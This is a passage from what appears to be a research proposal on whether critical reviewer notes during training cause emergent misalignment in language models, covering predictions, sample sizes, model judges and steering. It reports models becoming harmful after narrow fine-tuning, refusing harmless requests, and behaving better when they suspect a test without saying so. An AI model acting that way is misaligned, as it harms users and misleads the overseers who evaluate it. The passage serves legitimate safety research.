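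The shift is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model misbehaves at every opportunity after training. Models trained on one set of wrong maths answers scored zero on the eight standard questions, but their shift on deception was 0.31. Many of the questions should be innocent, because Rao and colleagues found no strong sign of emergent misalignment when they used a standard set of harmful requests instead.

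Excessive refusal needs a separate score. EMERGE counts a refusal as good conduct for dangerous content and some other behaviours, so a chatbot that refused everything would look safe. The most useful test requests are harmless ones that resemble the penalised kind, such as a widow asking how to close her late husband's email account, along with ordinary requests about cooking or tax.

The researchers should measure self-description with graded ratings, forced choices between two descriptions, and repeated open questions. Forced choices aren't enough on their own, because some harmful models choose the description that calls them aligned. The researchers should also record how much the answers vary, because a model that describes itself differently every time has a different problem from one that consistently calls itself untrustworthy.

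Finally, the experimenters should repeat the questions about distant domains in prompts resembling the training data, since they would otherwise miss conditional misalignment. Some of these prompts should mention email accounts, and others should contain a reviewer's note, because the notes could themselves become a trigger.

### What each view predicts

The table shows the predicted harm in distant domains, compared with the original model. A plus sign means more harm, two plus signs mean even more, a minus sign means less, and 0 means little change. A question mark means the view is consistent with either result.

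| Training signal | Note | Labelling theory | Persona selection | Spread to similar requests | Damage to existing character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | + | + | + | + |
| Imitation | Act | + | + | + | + |
| Imitation | Character | ++ | ++ | + | ++ |
| Imitation | Act, with affirmation | 0 | + | + | + |
| Penalty | None | 0 | − | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty | Act | 0 | − | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty | Character | + | ? | 0 | + |
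| Penalty | Act, with affirmation | − | − | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty and good reply | None | 0 | − | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty and good reply | Act | 0 | − | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty and good reply | Character | + | ? | 0 | + |
| Penalty and good reply | Act, with affirmation | − | − | 0 | 0 |

These entries are interpretations, and defenders of each view might change some of them. Labelling theory doesn't explain first offences, so its plus signs for imitation with no note or with criticism of the act come from the experiments, not from Becker. Its entries for affirmation come from Braithwaite. Li and colleagues tested only imitation, so the zeros for penalties are extrapolations from their view.

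In the persona selection model, a penalty and a note about bad character are conflicting evidence about what the assistant is like. Marks and colleagues count both the assistant's conduct and descriptions of it as evidence, but they don't specify how much weight each deserves. If the note outweighs the penalty, their account and labelling theory both predict more harm after criticism of character, so that result would support both views. The reversed labels would help to separate them. For Becker, a false accusation can have the same effect as a true one. On the persona account, criticism attached to harmless answers should do less damage, because the model is also learning to give those answers.

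The other measurements help distinguish the remaining views. If training spreads mainly to similar requests, notes about character should change how the model answers questions about itself, which resemble the notes, but not its advice on medicine or money. If the notes damage an existing character, self-descriptions should become both worse and more varied. Under all four views, the penalty should reduce the penalised behaviour. Excessive refusal should rise most where the penalty is not paired with a good reply, regardless of the note, unless criticism of character also makes the model timid.

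### What would count against labelling theory

The result most damaging to labelling theory would be a model that accepts the label but behaves no worse. For example, a model penalised with criticism of its character might call itself untrustworthy far more often than one penalised with criticism of the act, yet be just as harmless in domains far from the one where it was penalised.

If the self-descriptions don't change either, the theory can still be defended, because Becker defines a deviant as somebody to whom others have *successfully* applied the label. But this defence would become less convincing with each new wording that failed, and developers needn't worry about a label that is never successfully applied.

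The theory would also lose support if criticising the model's character improved its behaviour, as the word "cheater" did for people who had not yet cheated, or if neutral notes did as much harm as critical ones. Separately, Braithwaite's advice would fail if criticising the act had the same effect whether or not the model's character was also affirmed.

A statistically insignificant difference is not evidence that there is no difference. The researchers should decide beforehand the largest difference they would treat as unimportant, perhaps one percentage point, and claim a null result only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

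### Changing the self-description separately

Even if notes criticising the model's character worsen both its self-description and its conduct, the change in self-description may not cause the change in conduct, because the notes could affect each directly. The researchers therefore need to alter the self-description after the main training and check whether the model's conduct changes too.

Suppose the model criticised for its character gives harmful answers 5% of the time, and the model criticised for its act does so 2% of the time. The researchers train a copy of the first model on a few hundred favourable answers to questions about itself until its self-description matches the second model's. If the copy gives harmful answers 3% of the time, the gap has shrunk from three percentage points to one.

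Some of that improvement may come from any benign training, so another copy should train on equally long answers about, say, a fictional brand of printer. If this copy's rate falls to 4%, only one of the three points is due to the self-description:

share due to self-description = (4% − 3%) ÷ (5% − 2%) ≈ 33%

In the reverse test, researchers give the better model an unfavourable self-description and check whether it becomes more harmful. People or an unmodified model should write the descriptions in both tests, because text written by a misaligned model may pass on that model's traits whatever the text is about.

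Researchers could also check this by steering the model, which needs no further training. Vetter and colleagues strengthened single features to produce misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and used the same method to bring misaligned models nearly back to normal. They were looking for features that control harmful conduct. In this experiment, researchers would subtract the pattern that accompanies bad self-ratings and compare the effect with that of subtracting random patterns of the same size. Weckauff and colleagues did not run this test.

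### How many answers and how many runs

The main comparison should be harm in distant domains after a penalty, with criticism of character in one cell and of the act in the other. Suppose the true rates are 5% and 2%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The standard formula for the number of independent answers in each cell is

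n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen error rates. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.05, the bracket is 0.0671 and the divisor is 0.0009, so n is about 585.

But answers from one training run are not independent. If a run happens to go badly, all its answers are likelier to be harmful. With m answers from each run and a correlation of ρ between answers from the same run, the requirement becomes

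total answers = 585 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Nobody knows ρ for this experiment. A value of 0.01 would mean that individual runs typically differ from an average rate of 5% by about two percentage points. With 200 answers per run, each cell would then need about 1,750 answers, or nine runs. Ten would be safer, because the researchers also have to estimate the variation between runs from those few runs. Asking more questions can't replace more runs, because at this correlation even a million answers from a single run give only about as much information as 100 independent ones.

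Most current studies use far fewer runs. Domingues and colleagues trained each of their 104 combinations of model and dataset once, and they acknowledge that their error estimates leave out variation between runs. Ten runs in each of 18 cells makes 180, which is affordable for a small model. A group with less money could start with 40 runs, ten in each of four cells: imitation without a note, the penalty with a neutral note, the penalty with criticism of the act, and the penalty with criticism of character.

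These figures cover one comparison chosen in advance. With five measurements and 18 cells, some differences would appear significant by chance, so the researchers should treat results from the other comparisons as hypotheses to test in a second experiment.

### Judges that are models

Another language model would have to grade the answers, and its errors could be larger than the effect. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded the same answers repeatedly while changing the judge and the cut-off for "misaligned", and the share graded misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. When Li and colleagues compared their judge's scores with a person's on 200 answers, the correlation was only about 0.60, and different judge models agreed with one another no better.

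Judging errors that affect every cell equally still make a real difference harder to detect. If the judge catches 70% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of sound ones, true rates of 2% and 5% appear as 4.3% and 6.4%. The gap shrinks from three percentage points to two, and each cell needs about 1,960 independent answers instead of 585. The researchers should fix the cut-off beforehand, use two judges from different companies, hide from the judges which cell each answer came from, and have several people read a random sample of the answers.

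Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular artistic tastes and on crude but harmless jokes about excrement. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. A 5% rate after training on criticism of character could therefore come entirely from training on odd text, so the comparison with neutral notes is very important.

### Small models and later training

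Results from one small model may not apply to others. On Domingues and colleagues' scale, the average shift after harmful training was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Part of Ministral's shift may be lost competence, and Qwen may have barely shifted because its training method left part of most of its layers unchanged. The experiment should therefore use several models and check that imitation training changes each one before drawing conclusions from how it responds to penalties. Only the companies that make the largest models could run the same test on them.

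Companies also train their models further after any safety penalty. Tice and colleagues found that models with very different early training gave similarly extreme answers after they were all fine-tuned on harmful advice, so later training can override the effects of earlier training. To test whether an effect would last until release, the researchers could train copies from each cell with the same reinforcement learning on maths and programming, then repeat all five measurements.

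### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave well because it thinks somebody is testing it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic's own audit looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts. But as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

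The model in this experiment would learn from thousands of reviewer notes that somebody reviews its answers, and it might behave better for that reason alone. The neutral notes control for some of this because they also mention a reviewer, but a critical reviewer may teach a model more caution than a neutral one. Criticism of character could then appear harmless, or even helpful, only because it made the model more careful when tested.

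Discarding every answer in which the model mentions a test would not solve this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so a model may suspect a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Discarding these answers would also remove evidence of real misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that its surroundings are simulated.

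A better approach is to vary how much the questions look like a test. Half could be obvious test questions and half messages from real users, with their typing errors and irrelevant details. If criticism of character makes a model more harmful only on the real messages, an experiment that used only obvious test questions would miss the effect.
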